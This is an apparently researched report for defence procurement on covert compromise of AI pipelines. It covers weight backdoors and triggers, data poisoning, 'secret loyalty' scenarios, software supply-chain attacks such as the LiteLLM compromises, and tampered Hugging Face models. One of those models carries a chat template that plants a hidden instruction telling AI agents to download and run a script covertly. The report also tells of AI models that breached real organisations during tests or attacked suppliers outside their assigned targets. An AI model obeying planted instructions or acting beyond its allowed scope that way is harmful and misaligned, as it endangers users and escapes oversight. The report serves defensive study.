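# Covert compromise of AI pipelines: the published cases and what they mean for defence procurement

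## What is a covertly compromised AI pipeline, and what is publicly known about such cases?

An AI pipeline is everything that goes into a deployed AI system: data, training code, software packages, model files, hardware and later updates. A covert compromise is a secret change to any of these parts that makes the finished system behave differently from how its owner expects. The change may be made several suppliers upstream of the buyer and may have no visible effect for a long time.

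AI pipelines have many components. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) measured a reference set of 48 open-source projects of the kind that production AI systems use. Including indirect dependencies, the set drew on 11,508 packages and came to roughly 392 million lines of code, not counting data, models or chips. Few organisations have a full view of their own pipeline. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a British study by Plexal and GCSCC, a cyber security centre at Oxford University, found that 78% of participants had limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain, though its survey had only 18 respondents, from 13 organisations.

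Defence ministries have invested in these pipelines quickly. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites a rise in the potential value of US Department of Defense AI contracts from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. The public record of covert compromise has grown unevenly. It contains confirmed attacks on the software around models and extensive laboratory work on the models themselves, but for weapons it consists mostly of scenarios.

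### A drone's image recogniser, from first picture to field update

A small military drone might use an image recogniser, a model that assigns each picture from the drone's camera to a class such as tank, lorry or ambulance. The model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, determine how it classifies pictures. Training software, not a programmer, sets these numbers by running labelled pictures through the model and adjusting the weights a little at a time until the outputs mostly match the labels. An engineer who opens the finished file will find millions of numbers but no line that defines a tank.

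Banerjee and Aarne describe how an adversary might want such a drone to work normally until a specific visual marker appears on the battlefield, then malfunction or not engage the target. The hidden behaviour is a backdoor (some sources write "trojan"), and the marker is its trigger. The drone is hypothetical, but an attacker would have an opening at every stage of its production, and researchers have demonstrated several of those openings on other systems.

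*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) points out, in a discussion of NATO's AI strategy, that good labelled data is scarce in military settings, so a developer may have to fall back on open datasets. Anyone who can add to those datasets can carry out data poisoning, which means placing material in training data to change what a model learns. If enough pictures of tanks carried the same marker and a wrong label, an image recogniser trained on them would learn to tie the marker to the wrong class. A dishonest labeller could get the same result by mislabelling pictures already in the set. Plexal and GCSCC warn that errors become difficult to trace once a developer contracts out the labelling.

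Developers seldom train a recogniser from scratch. They usually download a pre-trained model, often from a model hub (a public site for sharing models, such as Hugging Face), and fine-tune it, which means training it further for their own task. The downloaded model may already contain a backdoor. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) reports a demonstration called BadBone, in which researchers planted in image models a backdoor that stayed inert until users adapted the models. The trigger succeeded 0.10% of the time in one test before adaptation, no more than in a clean model, and close to 99% of the time on standard tests after adaptation. The experiment used prompt learning, which needs less computation than full fine-tuning, so the result may not hold for developers who adapt models in other ways.

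During training, a malicious software package can let an intruder into the developer's machines. Once training is finished, anyone with permission to overwrite the stored weights file can replace or edit it. Microsoft researchers have demonstrated an editing technique, Lazarus, that alters fewer than ten rarely active neurons (the elementary computing units of a model) and needs no retraining, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). The edited model behaved normally in standard safety evaluations but issued an attacker's command when the trigger appeared. Lazarus targets AI agents that run commands on a computer, so applying the result to a drone's recogniser is an extrapolation.

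Next the developer compresses the weights to fit the drone's small processor. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that this step, called quantisation, produces a file with the same name but different numerical behaviour, so tests on the original do not strictly cover the copy that flies. An attacker can also tamper with the processor. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes HAMLOCK, an attack in which researchers at the Universities of Tennessee and Florida split a backdoor between the model and the chip. At most three altered neurons produce a signal when the trigger appears, and two small circuits in the chip turn that signal into a wrong answer. In the simplest version of the attack, the altered model and chip together misclassified every picture containing the trigger. Without the malicious chip, the same model misclassified fewer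 than one in a hundred of those pictures, so a buyer who tested the drone's model on a laboratory computer would find nothing wrong.

After delivery, updates replace the weights file that the buyer tested with a new one, so whoever controls the update channel controls the recogniser. The SolarWinds attack of 2020 is a confirmed case of this kind in ordinary software: intruders hid malicious code in an update to a product that many governments used. The developer may also use pictures from the field in the next round of training, so an alteration made late in the pipeline can reach the training data at its start.

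### What a hash, a signature and an attestation prove

A model file can carry ordinary malware, which buyers should distinguish from a backdoor. Microsoft separates malicious code in a model file, which runs when someone loads the file, from hidden behaviour in the weights. Malware scanners look for malicious code, and a backdoor in the weights contains none for them to find.

Suppliers have three basic integrity checks to guard against alteration between developer and user. A file hash is a short string computed from a file's contents; if a single bit of the file changes, so does the string. A signature adds cryptographic proof of who vouched for the file. A build attestation is a signed record of which system built a piece of software and from what source.

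| Check | What it establishes about the drone's weights file | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | The file is identical to the one whose hash the developer recorded | A backdoor that was in the weights before the developer computed the hash |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key approved the file | The same backdoor, and any file that a thief signs with a stolen key |
| Build attestation | A signed record links the file to a training system and its inputs | Poisoned data among those inputs, or an intruder in the training system |

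Banerjee and Aarne highlight the model swap, in which an adversary trains a poisoned model separately and substitutes it for the real one. They consider hashes and signatures at every stage of development the most promising defence. If the attacker can't alter the developer's record of the correct hash, comparing the file's hash with that record immediately reveals a swap.

A chain of hashes does not reveal tampering that happened before the first hash. A buyer of ordinary software can sometimes detect tampering by rebuilding the program from its source code and comparing the two files. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that this check does not work for training, because processor scheduling and the rounding of numbers introduce small variations that compound over millions of steps. Two honest runs of the same procedure therefore end in different weights, and a mismatch does not prove tampering.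 If an intruder controls the training cluster, the backdoored model will still have a valid chain of attestations. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest using hashes to verify every step that gives repeatable results, such as data preparation and quantisation, and relying on attestation only for training itself. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, similarly concludes that provenance records in general improve transparency but do not establish that a model behaves safely.

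A correct file also does not guarantee that the weights in use are correct. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* reports that the security firm Eclypsium remotely altered the weights of a running model in the memory of an Nvidia computing platform. The attack took less than a minute, but it required access to the network that manages the servers, and certain security settings had to be off. Checking the hash of the file on disk would not have detected the change, because it was made in memory.

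Specialists disagree about how serious a threat direct editing of weights is. Banerjee and Aarne rank it below data poisoning because it leaves clear traces. A developer who compares a saved copy of the weights with earlier copies would notice weights set to zero or a sudden loss of performance. But their examples are crude edits that damage a model, whereas Lazarus leaves ordinary performance intact. Comparing copies still helps. Microsoft's researchers found that AI agents could pick out the altered neurons, but reliable detection required the original, unmodified weights, which a defence buyer who receives only the final file does not have.

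### Sabotage, subversion and secret loyalty

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model by what the attacker gains. Sabotage makes the model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run, while subversion makes it serve the attacker. A drone that confuses tanks with lorries on every flight has been sabotaged, and routine performance tests should reveal the problem. A drone that spares only vehicles with the enemy's marker has been subverted, even though each failure on its own looks like a malfunction.

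One way to grade subversion is by sophistication. The lowest grade is systematic bias, such as a language model that favours the Chinese Communist Party's line across many subjects. Evaluators can find this bias by asking enough questions, because it appears across many answers, but removing it is harder and people disagree about what counts as neutral. A triggered backdoor is more serious because it can stay inactive during evaluation and activate only in deployment. The highest grade is a secret loyalty, in which a model schemes for the attacker across many situations without needing a trigger.

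The same technique, such as poisoned data, may produce either a backdoor or a secret loyalty, but a secretly loyal model can also plan, adapt and hide. Secret loyalty is therefore irrelevant to the drone's recogniser, which only sorts pictures, but relevant to general-purpose agents that write code or analyse intelligence. Banerjee and Aarne judged in 2026 that models still lacked the situational awareness and agency for secret loyalty but might acquire them in the near future, so this report treats it as a scenario for now.

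### Incidents, demonstrations, test programmes and scenarios

Writing on this subject often mixes four very different kinds of evidence. Confirmed incidents affected real users and provide evidence of what attackers actually do. Demonstrations, such as Lazarus or HAMLOCK, show that something is possible under conditions the researchers chose, which may include access that a real attacker would first have to gain. Government test programmes measure how well detectors work on models that the testers altered themselves. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main example, TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Scenarios are reasoned stories. Banerjee and Aarne open with one in which Chinese operatives poison a coding agent in 2028 and its developer takes nine months to notice.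 The nine months are part of the story and are not evidence of real dwell times, the intervals between a compromise and its discovery.

A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories from which the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned, and the text later let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. Banerjee and Aarne cite this case as proof that attacks on AI integrity already occur "in the wild". The model was a real product, but the person responsible was a lone researcher exposing a weakness. The case is best read as a demonstration on a live system, not as evidence of a hostile campaign.

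*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum published in April 2026 by the Israeli Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), presents four "real-world" case studies. Two of them, Tay and the Pravda network, were attacks on real users. Of these two, Tay is the only one for which the memorandum establishes that the attack changed a model.

Tay was a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. On 23 March 2016, a group of users began to feed it racist and inflammatory messages. It began producing Holocaust denial, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours of its launch, after more than 96,000 tweets. The incident is confirmed but was hardly covert, because the attackers planted no trigger and the damage was public within the day.

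The Pravda network is a real influence operation that uses Russian-linked websites, and links to these sites have spread through Wikipedia. Hershkovitz states that the network successfully poisons training data. The memorandum cites the links, altered articles and chatbots that gave no warning about the network's content, but this evidence does not establish that any model's weights changed.

The other two cases are demonstrations. Researchers from Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich showed in 2023 that outsiders could insert material into Wikipedia snapshots and LAION, a large index of captioned web images, both of which are used to train AI models. The warfarin case is a 2018 study of a model that predicts doses of a blood thinner. Poisoned samples changed the predicted dose for three quarters of the patients in the dataset, by 93% on average. No patient received such a dose, and Hershkovitz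 lists the work under the "real-world" heading but describes it as a research demonstration. An official who read only the list of cases would count twice as many real attacks as the text supports.

### The search for a confirmed military case

A limited search of news, the web and research papers found no publicly confirmed case of a state planting a backdoor in the weights of a fielded military model. Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus either. Hershkovitz comes closest to claiming state involvement, writing that several recent poisoning incidents at public model repositories trace back to state-aligned contractors and similar intermediaries. But the passage names no incident, and its footnote cites mainly attack studies and surveys.

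This absence of public cases should reassure a buyer only to the extent that a real case would be likely to become public, and both sides would have reasons to keep it secret. Banerjee and Aarne note that a state caught in such an operation faces diplomatic costs and possible retaliation, so it will work to avoid attribution. A victim that disclosed the compromise would be admitting that a weapon in service was unreliable and telling the attacker which backdoor it had found. Independent researchers find malicious packages and model files on public sites because anyone can download and inspect them, but nobody outside the programme can examine a drone's weights.

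Someone would have to discover a compromise before anyone could decide to keep it secret. Hershkovitz writes that many leading detectors do little better than random guessing under realistic conditions, though that claim relies heavily on one preprint about AI code generators. Even after finding a vulnerability, investigators might not know whether someone had planted it. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop vulnerabilities on their own by learning false shortcuts from their training data, such as a link between cows and grassy backgrounds, and that an attacker can potentially exploit these like planted triggers. If a drone ignored a marked vehicle, investigators would have to rule out such a shortcut before concluding that someone had tampered with the model. Tampering could also be mistaken for ordinary error. Scripps News describes a false AI-assisted intelligence report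 that almost led the US military to board a Chinese ship, and does not suggest that anyone had tampered with the model.

These obstacles multiply, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that defenders notice 30% of backdoors of this kind, can establish that half of those were deliberate, and publish 20% of the established cases. About 3% of such compromises would then become public. The public record would be almost as likely to be empty if one such compromise had occurred (97%) as if none had, so an empty record should barely change a buyer's estimate of whether one has occurred.

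The argument is not evidence that such backdoors are already in use. Banerjee and Aarne themselves think states are unlikely to invest heavily in sabotaging AI models at present levels of capability, and they describe poisoning public data as a "spray and pray" operation whose results the attacker cannot control. Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at Exabeam, objected similarly to talk of "sleeper agents" in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, saying that the research warrants preparation but the "framing gets ahead of the evidence".

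## How have attackers planted malicious code in the software that AI developers use?

Developers build AI systems largely from free packages that volunteers and small companies publish on open registries. An installer automatically downloads these packages and their dependencies (the other packages they need to run). Malicious code in any of them runs with the permissions of the person or machine that installed the package.

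Attackers have mostly used this access to steal credentials, the keys, passwords and tokens that people and programs use to log in to other systems. Published accounts of the incidents below describe stolen credentials and planted remote-control tools, but no altered model. Stolen credentials could still let an attacker alter a model, because they often give access to the storage where a developer keeps training data and weights.

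### From a borrowed name to a hijacked project

In December 2022 an attacker reached users of PyTorch, an open-source library for building and training AI models, without breaking into PyTorch itself. The project's daily test releases, known as nightly builds, depended on a package called torchtriton, which the project kept on its own server. The attacker uploaded a malicious package under the same name, which was still unclaimed, to PyPI (the Python Package Index), the main public registry for Python software. Python's standard installer gave the PyPI copy priority, so people who used it to install the Linux nightly build from 25 to 30 December also received a program that collected login keys and other private files and sent them to an outside server.

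The attack did not reach PyTorch's stable releases. Once the team learned of the package, it renamed the dependency and registered the old name itself. The apparent culprit described the upload as security research in a message, but the program took private data from real users, so the case counts as an incident rather than a demonstration.

Most malware on PyPI, the Python package registry, still relies on new packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that attackers typically give a package a name that resembles a popular one, or share it in the hope that someone will install it. With 700 to 800 new projects a day, the registry depends on outside researchers to spot the malicious ones. The attacks of 2026 were more dangerous because they put malicious code inside real packages that developers already used.

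In an attack on ordinary software, intruders put a backdoor in a SolarWinds update. They worked inside the company's build system, so SolarWinds signed the altered update with its own genuine signature. About 18,000 customers received it. The security firm FireEye found the backdoor in December 2020, roughly nine months after the first malicious updates went out.

A contributor who used the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. The contributor gained the right to publish releases and hid a backdoor in two of them. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it in March 2024, about five weeks after the first bad release, because logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long. As with SolarWinds, checking who had published the software would not have exposed the attack, because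 the releases came from the rightful publisher.

### March 2026: from a security scanner to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that passes requests from applications to whichever company's AI model the operator has chosen. It therefore holds keys to many AI services. Researchers at the security firm Sonatype gave this as a reason for attackers to target it, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026).

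The attack started with a different product, Trivy, a scanner from the company Aqua Security that searches software for known vulnerabilities. Aqua disclosed a break-in on 1 March 2026 and replaced its credentials over several days, but did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. The company later acknowledged that an intruder with a still-valid token could have copied the new credentials as Aqua issued them.

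On 19 March the criminal group TeamPCP published a malicious version of the scanner. Boost Security Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) describes how the group used one of Aqua's automated accounts to spread it across several download sites. The attackers also took over 75 of the 76 version labels on Trivy's add-on for GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that they made these labels point to the malicious release, so a project that requested an older version by its label could receive the new one.

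LiteLLM ran the Trivy scanner automatically whenever it tested and prepared a release. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, name three weaknesses in *Security Townhall Updates* that let attackers exploit this safety check. The build system did not fix ("pin") the version of Trivy, so it fetched the poisoned one. Every step of the build ran in one shared environment, where the scanner could read information meant for other steps. That environment also held long-lived passwords for publishing LiteLLM, including the one for PyPI. The scanner needed none of these passwords.

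On 24 March, at 10:39 UTC, the attackers used the stolen PyPI credential to upload a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.82.7, directly to the registry. They uploaded another, 1.82.8, 13 minutes later. PyPI accepted both because the credential was valid. LiteLLM's public source code on GitHub stayed clean, so a buyer who had reviewed it that morning would have found nothing wrong.

The malware searched each machine for cloud keys, database passwords and similar secrets, encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address chosen to look like LiteLLM's own. If it was running in a cluster, a group of machines managed together, it also tried to install a lasting backdoor on every machine in the group. In LiteLLM version 1.82.8, the malware ran whenever Python started, even if the user never opened LiteLLM.

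A mistake by the attackers exposed the malware. At the company FutureSearch, a plugin in the code editor Cursor installed the new version of LiteLLM as an indirect dependency. The malware started a second Python process, which triggered the malware again, and the copies multiplied until the machine crashed. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) calls this a bug in the malware. Its researcher Callum McMahon traced the crash to LiteLLM and raised the alarm. When users discussed the problem on LiteLLM's GitHub page, the owner's account closed the thread and hundreds of bots flooded it with messages, so FutureSearch concluded that the attackers probably controlled that account too.

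No scanner or audit made this discovery. If the attackers had tested their program more carefully, it could have collected the same credentials without any visible symptom, and the malicious versions might have stayed available for much longer.

### How long the March versions were available, and how many people downloaded them

Published figures for the length of the exposure range from 40 minutes to more than five hours, partly because they measure different periods. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives both the shortest and the longest figures, while an alert from NHS Digital (2026), a technology body of England's health service, gives close to three hours.

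| Source | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | The maintainers' statement of how long the versions were live before PyPI quarantined them |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | The registry's own measurement from upload to quarantine |
| NHS Digital | 2 hours 59 minutes | The time from 10:39 to 13:38 UTC, when the alert says the quarantine began |
| LiteLLM | 5 hours 21 minutes | The time from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC, during which LiteLLM warned users that a new installation might be malicious |

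PyPI's figure is the most reliable because PyPI received the reports and imposed the quarantine. Its timeline also rules out the 40-minute figure, because the first user report arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and staff took another 1 hour 12 minutes to act on it. The five-hour period ends when LiteLLM and PyPI had finished deleting the files. It is a sensible, cautious limit for users checking their own machines, but it overstates how long the files were available.

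During those two and a half hours, users and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times, by PyPI's count. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) gives a lower number, just over 40,000, but PyPI has more direct access to the data. Both counts cover only the malicious versions; LiteLLM ordinarily has 15 to 20 million installations a week. Downloads also don't measure the number of victims, since one company's build system may fetch the same package hundreds of times a day.

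At roughly 1,700 installations a minute, the total over the period would have been around 260,000. PyPI concluded from the two sets of numbers that between 40% and 50% of installations were set to fetch the newest version instead of a fixed one. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the program and everything it needs, were not affected because LiteLLM had fixed the versions inside it.

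The number of organisations that lost data remains uncertain. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a stolen 153-gigabyte archive and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK, another security firm, put the figures at about 2,500 organisations and 434,000 potentially exposed build systems. ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* (2026) adds CloudSEK's warning that a company's appearance in the data does not prove that anyone broke into it.

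### Credentials that outlive the clean-up

Stolen credentials keep working until their owner revokes them, even if a registry removes the malicious package within a few hours. Aqua was slow to replace its credentials, which let TeamPCP back into Trivy. The campaign then spread to other projects. Datadog Security Labs date the compromise of Telnyx, a Python package for telephone services, to 27 March, three days after that of LiteLLM. PyPI traces the Telnyx attack to the Trivy compromise too. PyPI staff had already removed the malicious LiteLLM files by 27 March, but this did not disable credentials that the attackers had stolen elsewhere.

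LiteLLM revoked its own stolen credentials within days and hired outside investigators, but it was compromised again in October 2026 through a key unrelated to the March theft. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), which follows the company's final account, an employee accidentally published a configuration file on 27 May that contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but they never revoked the master key.

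An unidentified attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days after the leak. In the agent system, the attacker found a GitHub token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's account. LiteLLM had intended the token only to let agents propose code changes but had not restricted it, so it gave control over all the company's repositories. Within minutes the attacker had used it to collect the tokens of two more engineers and had deleted the records of doing so, then went quiet for eleven days.

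The attacker then faced a considerably stronger release process than the one in March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists the improvements: releases went through a private repository, short-lived credentials replaced the stored PyPI password, and LiteLLM signed its Docker images. Only an account tied to one laptop in the office could approve a release. But at the start of that week the company had suspended the laptop rule to ship fixes faster, and had allowed any two engineers to start and approve a release between them. The attacker held two engineers' tokens, and so could do both steps alone.

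On 21 October the attacker switched off the protection on LiteLLM's code and pointed the release process at a copy of the project under "Berri-AI" instead of the genuine "BerriAI". The malicious version, 1.107.0, reached PyPI at 11:39 UTC. A researcher at the security firm Upwind reported it at 12:06, and PyPI quarantined it at 13:23, 1 hour 44 minutes after it appeared. Docker images with the same malware remained available until 14:20. People noticed the attack much sooner than the one in March, but the time from first report to quarantine was almost the same, at 77 minutes compared with 72 in March.

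The package again ran whenever Python started. It searched for AI coding tools' login files and queried LiteLLM's database for model settings and keys to AI services. It also checked every hour for new instructions and could run any code the attacker supplied, according to @IT's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026), which reports on an analysis by the Japanese firm GMO Flatt Security. An attacker with that much control over a gateway could read an organisation's requests to its models or redirect them to a different model, though the published analyses do not report that this one did.

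Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites an estimate by the cloud security firm Wiz that the bad version was downloaded about 49,000 times. According to the security firm Socket, LiteLLM was by then usually downloaded about 23 million times a week, which would mean about 237,000 downloads while the bad version was on PyPI. The bad version's share would then be about a fifth, down from the 40% to 50% that PyPI calculated for March. More users may have pinned their versions after the first attack, but the comparison is rough because the estimates come from different firms with different methods.

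Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was using stolen credentials for Amazon's cloud service to check which AI models the credentials gave access to. A victim that replaced its credentials the next morning was too late to prevent their first use.

The cause of the October attack was a key that someone had forgotten to revoke, but for two days LiteLLM suspected that the attacker had exploited a recently patched vulnerability and copied tokens from an internal server's logs. Several outlets repeated this before the company corrected the account on 23 October. An auditor who relied on those first reports would have looked for an unpatched server instead of an unrevoked key.

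### Valid build attestations on malicious packages

Between the two LiteLLM attacks, another campaign spread malicious packages that carried valid build attestations, which many buyers regard as strong evidence of a clean supply chain. Researchers at Aikido Security discovered the coordinated attack, nicknamed Mini Shai-Hulud, on 11 May 2026. According to a notice from LiteLLM, it affected more than 170 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, and two on PyPI. The victims included TanStack, a family of libraries for building web applications, and the French AI company Mistral, whose Python package lets programs call its models.

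An attestation proves only where a package came from, so it can be accurate even when the package is malicious. If an attacker gets malicious code into a project's real release process, that process builds the package and signs a record of the build, so the package passes verification.

Attestations do expose attacks that bypass the project's build system. In March the attackers took LiteLLM's password and uploaded their files from outside that system, so they could not have produced an attestation from LiteLLM's normal release process. PyPI points out that a missing attestation can be a sign to users that something is wrong. But LiteLLM did not adopt the publishing method that supplies attestations until after the attack.

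Both patterns had already appeared in December 2024, when attackers compromised Ultralytics, whose software many developers use to train image recognisers. The first malicious versions came out of the project's own build process with valid attestations. After the maintainers removed them, the attackers used an old publishing token that nobody had revoked to upload more versions, which had no attestations. This difference helped investigators reconstruct what had happened, and PyPI published an analysis of the case. The malware used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency and did not interfere with the image recognisers, but it ran on the kind of machine where a developer might train the drone's model.

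The October attack on LiteLLM falls between these patterns. The company admitted that its pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malware, so a buyer who checked only the signature on the Docker image would have accepted it. But the image's build record named "Berri-AI/litellm" as the source, and anyone who compared this with the correct name would have noticed the extra hyphen. The record's value depended on whether the buyer had written down the expected source beforehand.

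Comparing the package with the public source code would also have worked. GMO Flatt Security found three files in the October package that were not in the GitHub version, and FutureSearch noticed in March that GitHub had no release matching the one on PyPI. It would not help against an attacker who had also changed the public source. LiteLLM replaced its signing key two days after the October attack and stopped using a stored key in November. That protects against theft of the key, but the October attacker had not needed to steal it.

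The confirmed effects of the May campaign on AI companies were limited. Mistral confirmed that attackers had published malicious versions of its packages. In version 2.4.6 of the Python package, the malicious code ran as soon as a program loaded the package. LiteLLM was not affected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and never loads its software. OpenAI confirmed that the malware had reached employee devices and that the attackers had taken some credentials from internal code repositories. It reported no evidence of access to customer data or changes to its products. The attackers claimed more than the companies confirmed, but a group that sells stolen data profits from exaggerating what it holds, so such claims need separate proof.

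### AI agents as a source of attacks

AI agents have begun to carry out such attacks themselves, in at least one case against real systems. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July 2026 that three of its models had broken into real organisations during security evaluations that staff had set up incorrectly. One model published a malicious package on PyPI that ran on 15 systems. No criminal had directed the models. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a simulation run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers outside its assigned targets in 29.2% of runs, although nobody had asked it to. An older OpenAI model did so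 in 6.3%. The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards for the test, so the percentages do not predict how often the public version would do this.

### Whether the attacks reached defence suppliers

Mistral, which supplies the French armed forces, and OpenAI, which has worked under contract for the US Department of Defense, have confirmed that these attacks affected them. The effects they confirmed in May 2026 involved published packages, employee devices and credentials, not military systems. The SolarWinds attack reached further into government. US officials counted nine federal agencies among the organisations the intruders had entered, and Microsoft and FireEye, both government suppliers, found the intruders in their own networks.

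The evidence is weaker for LiteLLM. CloudSEK and Hudson Rock have publicly named mainly large technology companies, such as Nvidia, Samsung, Cisco and Amazon's cloud division, although TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* refers in its headline to some of the world's "most sensitive organizations". Cisco and Amazon sell to the US military, and their presence in the data shows possible exposure, but coverage of the two attacks names no arms manufacturer or defence ministry as a confirmed victim.

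TeamPCP appears to have sought credentials in general rather than military secrets, since its malware collected whatever it found on any machine that installed it. One part of the campaign did select its targets by country. Help Net Security reported that researchers at Aikido found a program that erased machines in Iran. A defence supplier could have been infected without being singled out, and might not know that it had used LiteLLM at all. FutureSearch received its malicious copy through an editor plugin, and a supplier that keeps no record of indirect dependencies would have had no list to check for LiteLLM.

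## Have model files been altered between the developer and the user?

Attackers have altered model files and passed them to users. In the confirmed cases, they uploaded altered or imitation models to Hugging Face under their own accounts rather than breaking into the original developer's page. Anyone may copy an open-weight model, change it and publish the result. In *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, a study for the firm Pillar Security, Fogel (2025) adds that community members compress and redistribute models so widely that tracing a copy's origin is extremely difficult.

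### What comes with the weights

A program that runs a model needs code to rebuild it in memory and settings that control, for example, how it picks the next word. A language model also comes with a chat template, a short script that formats every prompt before the model receives it. The template marks which words come from the user and can add standing instructions that the user never sees. It can also add text only under certain conditions, such as when the user mentions a particular subject. Someone who edits the template can therefore give a model hidden instructions without changing its weights. The drone's image recogniser has no chat template, but an assistant that summarised intelligence reports would have one.

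File formats package these parts differently. Many PyTorch models use pickle, a format whose files can run code when a program opens them. Safetensors is a safer format for weights. GGUF, popular for running language models on ordinary computers, puts compressed weights, settings and the chat template in a single file.

Fogel found that the scanners on Hugging Face, from Protect AI and JFrog, looked only for malicious code. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) likewise argue in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* that operators routinely verify weights and program files but protect templates and settings poorly.

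| Part of the download | What it does | What ordinary malware scans look for |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine the model's answers | Code hidden in the file, but not how the weights make the model behave |
| Loading code | Rebuilds the model in memory | Dangerous commands, which are the scanners' main target |
| Chat template | Formats every prompt and can add instructions | Code, but not malicious instructions in ordinary language |
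| Settings | Control matters such as word choice | Code, but not whether someone has changed a value |

Scanners can miss malicious code too. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models that gave an outsider remote control of any computer that ran them. Picklescan, the tool Hugging Face used to check pickle files, did not flag them. The uploader had packed the models in an unusual archive format and deliberately broken the files partway through. Picklescan reported an error at the break but missed the dangerous commands before it. Screenshots suggest the models stayed on the site for more than eight months. ReversingLabs, the security firm that found the models, thought they looked more like a test of a new technique than a campaign. Hugging Face removed them and improved the scanner.

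*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026), a self-published and unverified report from March 2026, describes a cruder fake. The supposed language model was a 10.2-kilobyte file with no real weights, so anyone who checked the file size would have spotted it. Yet every scanner on the site had either passed it or not finished checking, and it was downloaded 108 times in three days.

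### Five tampered models in November 2026

On 26 November 2026 malspark, a security research group, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. It read 572,184 chat templates without running any model and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. All five were advertised as giving "uncensored" answers (ThreatRoundup, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT*, 2026). The incident is confirmed because the malware was real and publicly available, although the published reports identify no infected user.

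The first account, Mir2k, had attached a Windows program to the end of two model files, after the weights. Software that runs GGUF models never reads that part of the file, so both models loaded and answered normally. Their chat templates were clean until 26 November, when the account replaced them with templates containing an instruction to begin every reply with a line for PowerShell, the Windows command tool. Pasting the line into PowerShell would extract and start the hidden program, which could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, capture the webcam and mine cryptocurrency. These are ordinary criminal aims, and ThreatRoundup links neither account to a known group.

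The three models from the second account, timdedid, contained a malicious template but no hidden program. When a user's message included the words "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction that told any AI agent with access to PowerShell to download a script and run it out of sight. malspark could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. Comparing the files' hashes would have shown that all three were identical, although one carried the name of a newer version of Qwen, Alibaba's model family.

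Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the live files. Sources differ on how long the Windows program had been there. ThreatRoundup dates the Mir2k pages to 22 November, while HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* dates the first model to 14 November and the second to 16 November. The program was therefore dormant for four to twelve days before the new templates activated it. malspark published its findings a day later, and Hugging Face had removed all five models by 29 November.

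A buyer who had recorded the hash of a Mir2k file on 25 November would have noticed the change of template the next day, but the file they hashed already contained the malware.

### Downloads and infections

The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, 黃's report for the Hong Kong outlet HK01, gives 2,807 by the time they were removed. malspark's headline presented the earlier figure as "2400+ Victims", which the evidence does not support, because loading the models infected nobody. A Mir2k user had to paste the command into PowerShell, and a timdedid user had to have given an AI agent permission to run commands. The two Mir2k models accounted for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads, but copies from before 26 November did not contain the instruction to print the command, and the published figures do not separate those copies from later ones.

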